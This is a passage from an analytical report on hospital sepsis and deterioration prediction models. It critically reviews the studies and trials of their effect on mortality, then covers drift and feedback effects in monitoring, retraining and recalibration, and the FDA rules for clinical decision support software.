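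The main objection is that clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They may have confirmed an alert quickly when the patient had an obvious infection that they knew how to treat, and hesitated when the diagnosis was unclear. Suppose 12% of patients with obvious infections die, compared with 20% of those with unclear ones, and quick confirmation makes no difference to either group. If obvious infections make up 80% of the patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and 40% of the rest, mortality is 13.6% with quick confirmation and 16.8% without it. The different mix of patients alone produces a gap of 3.2 points, almost the same as in the TREWS study.

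Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives another possible explanation, that patients who waited longer may have had an overstretched care team. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study, replied that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The researchers claim only to have found an association. They also excluded patients who had been given antibiotics before the alert, because doctors were already treating them. But a doctor can suspect an infection before ordering a drug, and medical records don't fully show how clear the diagnosis looked at the bedside.

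The study could also underestimate the benefit of a quick response if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients and the adjustment for severity was incomplete.

Even with perfect adjustment, the study could not show whether having TREWS reduces mortality, because every patient in the comparison was at a hospital that used it. The study compared quick and slow responses to an alert, and some of the patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly would have been diagnosed quickly without one. The commentary that reports the 13% figure describes this work as a trial that showed reduced mortality, a stronger claim than the design supports.

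### COMPOSER before and after launch

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. The headline result, a 17% relative fall, compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER, allowing for season, illness and other factors. The estimated benefit is therefore 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), but more than half of it depends on a predicted rise in mortality that did not happen.

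Hospitals recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before launch and 7.9 after, an increase of 11%. If the roughly 110 extra cases were mild ones detected because of the alerts, and all those patients survived, mortality among the other patients would have been 10.5%, slightly higher than before launch. Winter infections could also explain the increase, since the period after launch ran from December to April. The typical severity score and lactate level did not change, which is some evidence against a large increase in mild cases.

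The improvements in treatment also look too small to explain the fall in deaths. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments and tests rose from an expected 48.4% to 53.4%. If that rise applied to all 1,152 patients, about 58 more received complete care. The paper estimates that 22 more patients survived, so complete care would have had to save more than one in three of those 58. The share who received timely antibiotics rose by only 1.8 percentage points, or about 21 patients. Some patients who would have received antibiotics within the time limit anyway may have received them sooner, which these figures would miss.

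Nurses received the alerts and chose a response from a list. Patients got antibiotics much sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately than when the nurse suspected no infection. For one example patient, the paper's regression estimates 7.7 hours after arrival instead of 14.5. The paper suggests this difference could plausibly explain the benefit, but the comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS result, because nurses call doctors about patients who look infected, and those patients would probably get antibiotics sooner anyway. Antibiotics came almost as early when the nurse reported that treatment was already under way, and in those cases the alert could have made little difference.

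Mortality fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more patients with little or no insurance. The study had no comparison group from the same period, though the researchers knew of no other improvement project running at the time.

### CHARTwatch and deaths under palliative care

CHARTwatch warns staff on a general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Over 19 months with the system, 1.6% of patients died without being in palliative care, compared with 2.1% in the 43 months before it (HospiMedica's *AI Based System Reduces Risk of Unexpected Deaths in Hospitalized Patients*).

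The choice of outcome makes this result hard to interpret. The system sent real-time alerts and twice-daily emails to nurses, and a daily email to the palliative care team. If that daily email led a dying patient to enter palliative care a few days earlier, the death would no longer count toward the outcome, even though the patient died on the same day. Earlier palliative care may be good for such patients, but it is a different benefit from preventing a death. A study of such a system should also report deaths from all causes.

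CHARTwatch classified about 25 patients a month as high risk while it was in use (482 in total), compared with about 39 a month in the earlier period (1,656 in total). A drop this large suggests that the ward's patients or record-keeping had also changed.

### RWJBarnabas and the automatic call for help

In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at its 11 hospitals that use the modified Epic Deterioration Index. When a patient's score reaches the highest band, the software directly notifies the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who go to patients outside intensive care. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

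After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. HIT Consultant (2026) reports this as proof of an 18% reduction in mortality, but odds and risks differ when deaths are this common. From a starting risk of 23.1%, 18% lower odds mean a risk of about 19.8%, a reduction of 3.3 percentage points, or 14%. The announcement gives no confidence interval.

The fall in deaths is surprisingly large. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, the response team received 122 more calls and, after adjustment, 33 fewer patients died. If the extra calls were the only cause, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Earlier calls for other patients and staff training may also have helped. The mix of patients in the high-risk group may also have changed. If training led nurses to take more measurements, more patients with brief abnormalities could have been classed as high-risk, which would lower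 the group's death rate.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the benefit to a combination of education, awareness, alerts and automatic calls, not to the index alone. Epic's index was not especially accurate when Shashikumar, Le and colleagues (2024) tested it on inpatients in San Diego. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Adult*, they report an AUROC of 0.721, a sensitivity of 30% and a PPV of 16%. If the fall in deaths is real, the team that answered the calls was probably responsible for much of it.

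A study of the same index at another academic hospital used a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only the first triggered alerts, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alerts. The study's conclusions apply only to patients near the threshold.

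In a study population of 9,938, alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. But an alert that brings a nurse and a doctor to the bedside can make a call to the response team unnecessary, so this outcome can improve without any change in the patient's health. A rise or fall in these calls is not in itself good or bad for patients, and researchers at RWJBarnabas treated a rise as part of the success.

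### Three randomised tests

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested the first Epic Sepsis Model in MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which tested a simple sepsis screening rule at five Saudi hospitals. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at four American hospitals of a model that learns from nurses' records.

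| Trial | Randomised by | Size | Effect on deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Tarabichi and colleagues | Patient | 598 patients | 3.9 points lower at 28 days | 8.2 lower to 0.4 higher |
| SCREEN | Ward start date | 60,055 patients | Risk ratio 0.85 in hospital, up to 90 days | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| CONCERN | Ward | 60,893 stays | Hazard ratio 0.64 in hospital | 0.53 to 0.78 |

The interval in the first row is a simple calculation from the trial's counts of 17 deaths among 285 patients with alerts and 31 among 313 without.

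#### A flag and a pharmacist

MetroHealth used the last digit of each patient's internal number to determine whether staff saw the alert. For half the patients, a score of 5 or more put a flag on the department's patient board and notified a pharmacist. For the others, the software recorded the alert without notifying staff. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others (p = 0.039). They also had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days, compared with 22.5 for the others (p = 0.011).

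The faster treatment is the more convincing result. Doctors ordered antibiotics sooner after the alert (0.6 hours against 1.4), and patients then received them sooner after the order (0.4 hours against 0.7). A pharmacist would be expected to help with the second step. Among the 341 patients whose alert came first, the median time to antibiotics was also shorter, at 2.7 hours with visible alerts and 3.6 without.

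The difference in deaths is probably mostly due to chance. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, saving 0.7 hours would lower a 28-day mortality of 9.9% to about 9.6%, not to the 6.0% in the trial. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, a Healthcare IT News interview, the director described the workflow as so effective that the trial ended early. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overestimate the benefit, since they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated it.

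This was the same type of model that had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. Tarabichi suggests that the results differed because MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department and judged it by how much it added to doctors' care. Not every hospital has had the same success. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports a study of past records in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotics in the emergency department. But in a randomised trial of a different model at one centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with alerts, compared with about 60% without, according to the 2025 review.

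#### A three-part rule in Saudi Arabia

SCREEN used qSOFA, which triggers an alert when a patient has two or more of three signs: breathing at least 22 times a minute, a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and an altered mental state. If the woman on the surgical ward was thinking clearly at 13:00, she would not have triggered an alert, because her breathing was the only sign present.

A trial of electronic sepsis screening began with the alerts hidden on all 45 wards. Every two months, the alerts became visible on another five wards chosen at random. After adjustment, 90-day in-hospital mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that staff were also more likely to test lactate and order fluids after an alert, which is a plausible explanation for the lower mortality.

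In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with alerts come from later months. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began partway through. The analysis adjusted for time, but its result could still be wrong if COVID-19 affected wards differently just as some of them began using alerts. The trial is still stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after studies. Its alerts used a rule that a nurse can apply without a computer, so a hospital cannot assume that it needs a learned model to reduce deaths.

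#### Nurses' worry as a signal

CONCERN estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating over the next 24 hours from patterns in nurses' records, such as extra measurements and notes. Every nurse and doctor on the patient's team sees the risk as a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list. The icon alerts doctors to nurses' suspicions that they might otherwise miss.

The trial assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and 37 to hide it, and ran for a year at each of two health systems. The hazard ratio of 0.64 is a very large effect for a coloured icon. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 with the same main figures. Liu summarises them in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*.

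Part of the effect may come from how the trial counted deaths. The analysis followed each patient only to the first of several events, including sepsis and an unplanned transfer to intensive care, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Death was the first event in 181 stays with the icon and 265 without (5.5 and 9.5 per 1,000 stays). There were 505 unplanned transfers with the icon and 377 without (15.3 and 13.5 per 1,000). Even if all the extra transferred patients later died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. Comparing all deaths in hospital, whatever event came first, would be a better test.

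The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted a doctor to discuss resuscitation with a dying patient, and the patient refused it, the death would not be counted. As with CHARTwatch, the system could then appear to prevent deaths when it had only caused them to be excluded from the results.

Rossetti and colleagues had planned to compare whole units, but patients often moved between units with and without the icon, so they compared individual patients instead. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The group without the icon had more intensive care units, 12 against 9, although the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care. The paper reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours, and its ratio of 0.914, give 8.6%.

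### Harms and costs

*Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* warns that sepsis screening may increase antibiotic use and resistant infections. Tarabichi and colleagues found no sign of this. About 68% of patients with visible alerts and 70% of the others received antibiotics, and the groups did not differ in fluids or in rates of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. But the trial had fewer than 600 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in a rare infection.

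In the SCREEN trial, fewer patients had drug-resistant bacteria or needed drugs to raise their blood pressure when alerts were visible, but more had *C. difficile* infections, emergency calls for a collapse, or new dialysis. The trial examined 11 secondary outcomes, so one or two of these differences may be due to chance. Patients who survive longer also have more time to develop complications. The COMPOSER study did not measure effects on patients without sepsis, who are the most likely to be harmed by a false alert.

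In the CONCERN trial, the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher with the warning icon (hazard ratio 1.25, 1.09 to 1.43). Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as a sign of earlier rescue, which it may be. But each transfer uses a bed that another patient may need, and Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt the system. RWJBarnabas reports no significant increase in such transfers.

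Studies report alert counts more often than staff time. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. If each alert took ten minutes, they would take up 39 hours a month across the two departments. Clinicians confirmed sepsis for 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, which leaves about 17,400 unconfirmed alerts at five hospitals over two years. That is roughly five a day at each hospital, which is manageable if different people share them.

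### Why results differ

The largest difference between these studies is probably who responds to the warnings. MetroHealth gave pharmacists a defined role, and RWJBarnabas sent its top alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. COMPOSER's developers chose nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and rarely has any one record open. None of these studies varied the responder while keeping the model the same, so they cannot show which choice works best. A hospital that adopts only the software cannot count on getting the same results.

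An alert's benefit also depends on how good care was before launch. If most patients already get antibiotics within an hour, an alert can save them little time. This may be why COMPOSER seemed to help at only one hospital, though the difference between the two hospitals could also be chance. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management*, a 2022 meta-analysis of sepsis alerts, found a weaker effect in intensive care, where patients already have continuous monitoring and a nurse close by, than in emergency departments and on general wards.

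A new alert can also add little to a warning system that staff already use, or fail for the same reasons as the old one. Duke University's innovation institute, DIHI, reports that automated alerts based on NEWS had not reduced deaths or transfers to intensive care at Duke and had caused alarm fatigue. SCREEN compared its alert with no visible alert, so its 15% reduction in deaths does not apply to an English hospital where nurses already calculate NEWS2 and call a doctor when it is high.

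To test whether a new model saves more lives than NEWS2, a hospital would need a trial that randomly assigns which of the two triggers a call to the same response team. In the Danish comparison, boosted trees correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. If hospital mortality is 2%, a trial would need about 17 million patients to detect the difference, even if the warnings saved every additional patient identified. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, boosted trees identified 78 more deaths per 10,000. If a fifth of those patients die, a trial would need about 80,000 of them, which is difficult but possible for a national health service.

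## Monitoring and updating a model in use

A model that helps patients in a trial can stop helping them later because patients, practice and data change over time. Such a change is called drift when it alters the model's performance. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found drift in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The team running a model has to detect drift and also do the harder task of telling it apart from changes that the model itself has caused. When an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

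### What changes after launch

Some changes are sudden and easy to date. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, which made models trained on the older codes less accurate. A new blood pressure monitor that reads slightly higher than the old one would shift every forecast that uses its readings. Better treatment can make a warning model overestimate risk, as it can with ten-year disease forecasts.

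Supply shortages can also change the data. During a national shortage of culture bottles, Penn Medicine in Philadelphia limited patients to one set of blood cultures every 24 hours from June to December 2024 (Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues, 2026, *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage*). One set is still enough to meet the Sepsis-3 rule, but if a shortage led doctors to test fewer patients, recorded sepsis would fall even if the number of infections stayed the same.

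A change in how often doctors order a test can affect a model more than a change in the test itself. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied models that predict death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. They detected no shift in the data when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. At another hospital, a change in the number of tests for heart failure and blood clots did cause a shift, and the AUROC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12.

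Several of a model's inputs often change together, which makes the cause of a change in performance hard to find. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration, notes that a change in how patients use health care can also affect their access to laboratory tests, and therefore which test results the model receives.

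### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

The best-known case of a sudden change is that of the first Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) had an alert on a given day. Three weeks after those cases, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) did. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

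Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this explains only part of the rise. The loss of patients who never had alerts would by itself have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional patients with high scores, many of whom were probably very ill with COVID-19.

The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. They could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

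### Drift that AUROC does not show

More recent studies have followed models for longer. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency department visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC in the later records was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training data. But the average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The 0.04 is artificially low, since a model will nearly match the totals in the data it was fitted to. Even so, a manager who monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the bed forecasts were off by about seven beds a day.

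Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893. Retraining every three months gave 0.892, so the extra work gained nothing.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) also found that calibration was worse without retraining. The calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 with none. If the calibration slope was 1, an intercept of 0.321 means about 26% of the children given a 20% risk of admission were admitted.

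A model does not always need full retraining. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive care deaths from 2010 to 2020 and found that the association with death differed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 adjusted risk factors. The model still ranked later patients well by risk, and its calibration slope stayed near 1, apparently because many of the changes offset each other. Only the calibration intercept shifted, and adjusting the baseline risk can correct that.

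Forecasts in a live warning system are meant to affect what happens to patients, but all three studies used old records, so their forecasts could not.

### How a useful model can appear to fail

In this invented example, 100 of 2,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 300 patients, including 60 of those 100. Staff give the flagged patients extra treatment and prevent 30 of the 60 from deteriorating.

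| | Without extra treatment | As recorded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events among 300 flagged patients | 60 | 30 |
| Events among 1,700 other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 20% | 10% |
| Event rate in patients not flagged | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Recorded sensitivity is 30 of 70 because the 30 prevented events are no longer counted in either the true alerts or the total number of events. The model has not changed and patients are better off, but a team that saw only the right-hand column might switch the model off.

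*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect, in which a model appears worse the more lives it saves. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and recorded PPV was about 65% below.

The last row of the table helps distinguish success from drift. If the model influences care only through its alerts, it cannot change the outcomes of patients who triggered none. If events fall only among flagged patients and treatment rises, this suggests that the alerts are working. If the event rate among the other patients has also shifted, something else has probably changed. This check fails if staff can see everyone's scores and act on those below the threshold, and it misses drift that affects only high-risk patients.

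### What retraining would teach the model

If the team retrained the model on the recorded outcomes, the new version would predict a 10% risk for patients like the 300, although their risk without the extra treatment is still 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 15%, the new version would send no alerts for these patients, staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and all 60 events would happen. Retraining on those events would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat.

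Recalibration has the same hazard. Lowering the predicted risks to match the recorded 10% would make the calibration plot look better but remove the alerts that lowered the rate to 10%.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use of models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. It found that retraining a model after it had been in use could make its performance worse (OR Manager, 2023). It also examined hospitals that introduce one model after another or use two at once. For example, a sepsis alert that leads to early antibiotics could prevent a kidney injury that a second model had predicted. The second model would then seem less accurate even if nobody had acted on its forecast.

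As a precaution, health systems can record which patients had an alert and how staff responded, so that a later team can identify the affected outcomes. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems start tracking these patients promptly. Few teams could reconstruct this history later from treatment records alone.

### When a harmful forecast looks accurate

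The opposite problem arises when a forecast of a poor outcome leads to less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients side effects, a hospital treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

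In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone has radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, the numbers are 60 and 20, because only the fast-growing tumours respond to it.

| | Everyone treated | Only good forecasts treated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
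| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

The paper proves when this happens in a simple setting, where a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. The model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment goes only to patients with a good forecast and does not harm either group, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. The new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it. A high AUROC before launch does not rule this out, because the proof does not depend on how accurate the model was.

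A high predicted risk of sepsis usually leads to more treatment, so a falling AUROC can be a sign that the alerts are working. If an alert prompted a harmful treatment, more of the flagged patients would deteriorate and the PPV would rise.

Checking calibration would expose the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for the fast-growing group but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Stable calibration is therefore not reassuring in a model meant to improve outcomes. Real hospitals are more complicated than this setting, though, because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and drift could hide or cause a change in calibration.

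Some harmful forecasts would pass even a calibration check. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. If 5 of 100 such patients would have woken with continued support, but doctors withdraw it from everyone, all 100 die and every forecast appears correct. A model trained on these records would learn the doctors' mistakes and remain well calibrated as long as the practice continued.

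Progress in treatment can go unnoticed for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to deny patients a machine that adds oxygen to the blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model excludes people who have had stem cell transplants, the hospital will never learn that better machines have improved their chances.

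### The remedies and their costs

Monitoring the inputs and alert rate takes little effort and does not require waiting for outcomes. If a hospital has 400 patients and 9% have an alert on a typical day, it should expect 36 alerts. With only chance variation, the count would be between 19 and 53 (three standard deviations either side) on nearly every day. At the 21% seen in 2020, there would be 84. A hospital should set its real limits from its own history, because the same patients often have alerts several days in a row.

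Subasri and colleagues used a more sensitive version of this idea. Their software tested whether the model's outputs over the latest 14 days differed significantly from those in a reference period. It found a shift in April 2020, during Toronto's first COVID-19 wave. But a change in inputs, such as an influx of younger patients, may be harmless. A model can also become less accurate with no change in its inputs, if a new treatment alters what usually follows a given set of readings.

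The researchers also updated the model whenever the software detected a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the original would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, whereas their models typically scored around 0.8 in the larger groups of patients. The study supports monitoring for shifts better than it supports automatic updates.

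When an outcome takes a long time to appear, a team can check the model's predictions against an earlier outcome for warning of a problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days.

Chart review can show why an alert looked wrong. Reviewers read the notes of flagged patients who did not deteriorate and judge whether treatment prevented deterioration. At 20 minutes each, 50 charts take about 17 hours. But reviewers cannot know what would have happened without treatment, and two reviewers may disagree about the same patient. They should also read the charts of patients who deteriorated without an alert. Sampling unflagged patients at random would waste most of the reviewers' time, because in the example only 2 or 3 in every 100 had an event.

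A third option is to estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back:

true PPV = recorded PPV + prevented events / flagged patients

true sensitivity = 1 − events without an alert / (recorded events + prevented events).

If the alerts led staff to treat 150 more patients, and treatment lowered each one's risk by 20 percentage points on average, the extra treatment prevented 30 events. The formulas then give the correct PPV of 20% and sensitivity of 60%. But an estimate of the treatment's effect based on records may be confounded. If the estimate were 10 points instead of 20, the corrected figures would be 15% and 53%, and the team would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

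Ansari and colleagues found that this correction worked well in simulations, where they knew the true answer. It applies only to models that make one prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts, so it does not yet suit most hospital sepsis models, which rescore patients every few minutes. Adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse, because the model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients whom treatment has protected.

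Withholding alerts for a random share of patients is the most trustworthy way to measure both the model's accuracy and its benefit, because these patients' outcomes show what happens without alerts. However, these patients lose any protection the alerts would have given them. To estimate a PPV of 20% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 246 patients whom the model flagged. In the example, about 49 of them would deteriorate, and alerts would have prevented about 25 of those events.

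Withholding alerts from some patients is easier to justify at launch, when nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in MetroHealth's randomised trial. Once staff rely on the alerts and there is good evidence that they help, withholding them means knowingly giving some patients worse care. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding alerts only for a short period after a major update, or only for scores just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. The second option would provide little evidence about patients with very high scores.

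There is no standard solution because each remedy misses part of the problem, relies on an assumption that the team cannot test, or puts patients at risk. Tracking deaths does not avoid the difficulty, because deaths can fall or stay the same for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy, as Ansari and colleagues point out. A hospital will usually have to combine the other methods and use randomisation only for decisions that those methods cannot settle.

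### A monitoring schedule

Many hospitals have no such plan. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance programme, even at large academic centres. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewees knew that models could deteriorate, but often nobody had the job of checking, so each task needs a named owner. The intervals below are a suggested but untested starting point for a sepsis model.

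| What to measure | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, wrong units, patients without scores | Daily, by software | On-call IT staff |
| Alerts per 100 patients, by ward | Daily, with a weekly review | Sepsis nurse and data analyst |
| Time from alert to bedside, and treatments given | Monthly | Ward managers |
| 50 charts, half with false alerts and half with missed events | Every three months | A doctor and nurse from another ward |
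| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, with and without an alert | After every 200 sepsis cases | Data analyst and clinical lead |
| Subgroup results, deaths among all patients, and whether to keep the model | Yearly | Hospital safety committee |

How often the team can check accuracy depends on the number of cases, because a calibration plot needs about 200 events. A hospital with 600 sepsis cases a year would reach that number every four months. Planned changes need a check before they happen. If the laboratory tells the team about a new test a month ahead, the team can run sample results from it through the model before any patient is affected.

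When a measure crosses its limit, the team should first look for a technical fault, because retraining a model on faulty data would build the fault into it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting errors caused by changes to information systems can be enough to restore performance.

Recalibration is appropriate if the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are consistently too high or too low, including among patients who had no alert. If the predicted risks are off only among patients who had an alert, and treatment has increased, the team should review the charts before changing the model.

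Retraining is appropriate when a lasting change in patients or care has made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The safest training records come from patients whose care the alerts did not affect, such as those in a silent test or those whose alerts the hospital withheld at random. Records from before launch are also unaffected by the model, but may be too old to reflect the change. The new version should run silently before it replaces the old one, and the hospital should keep the old one ready in case the update fails. At the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model, the first kept scoring patients in the background after the switch, so running two versions together is practical.

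The hospital should switch alerts off immediately if an essential input fails, or if there are more alerts than staff can check, as happened at Michigan in 2020. It should retire the model if repeated reviews show that alerts rarely change care. Someone on duty at any hour needs the authority to stop the alerts without committee approval, and ward staff need to know when the alerts are off. Nurses should continue to calculate NEWS2 throughout, so that the ward still has a warning system if the model stops.

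## Regulation and responsibility

In both the United States and the European Union, the legal duties to test and monitor a forecasting model depend mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. If regulators treat it as one, the maker usually has to provide evidence of its safety and performance before selling it. Otherwise, the hospital may be the only organization that checks whether the model is safe and accurate.

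### The American test for decision support software

American law treats software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease as a device, but since 2016 it has made an exception for some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exception. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body.
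2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a blood test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition depends on what counts as a pattern. The FDA includes repeated readings from a continuous glucose sensor and the waveform of a heart tracing, but generally not routine vital signs that staff take at separate times. The 08:00 and 13:00 pulse readings from the woman on the surgical ward would probably be ordinary medical information, whereas a pressure wave from a line in her artery would be a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, so a patch that records her pulse every five minutes is harder to classify.

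The fourth condition excludes most urgent warnings, because the FDA considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger an immediate escalation of care would also remain under oversight. This is close to how hospital staff use a deterioration score to decide when to call a rapid response team.

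The guidance does not bind makers or courts. A company can argue that its product meets the conditions in another way, but it then risks a dispute with the agency.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a later date on 29 January. Its commissioner presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate.

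The FDA has most clearly relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as too specific to qualify for the exception. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps makers of long-range risk scores more than makers of sepsis alerts, which still have to meet the condition on independent review.

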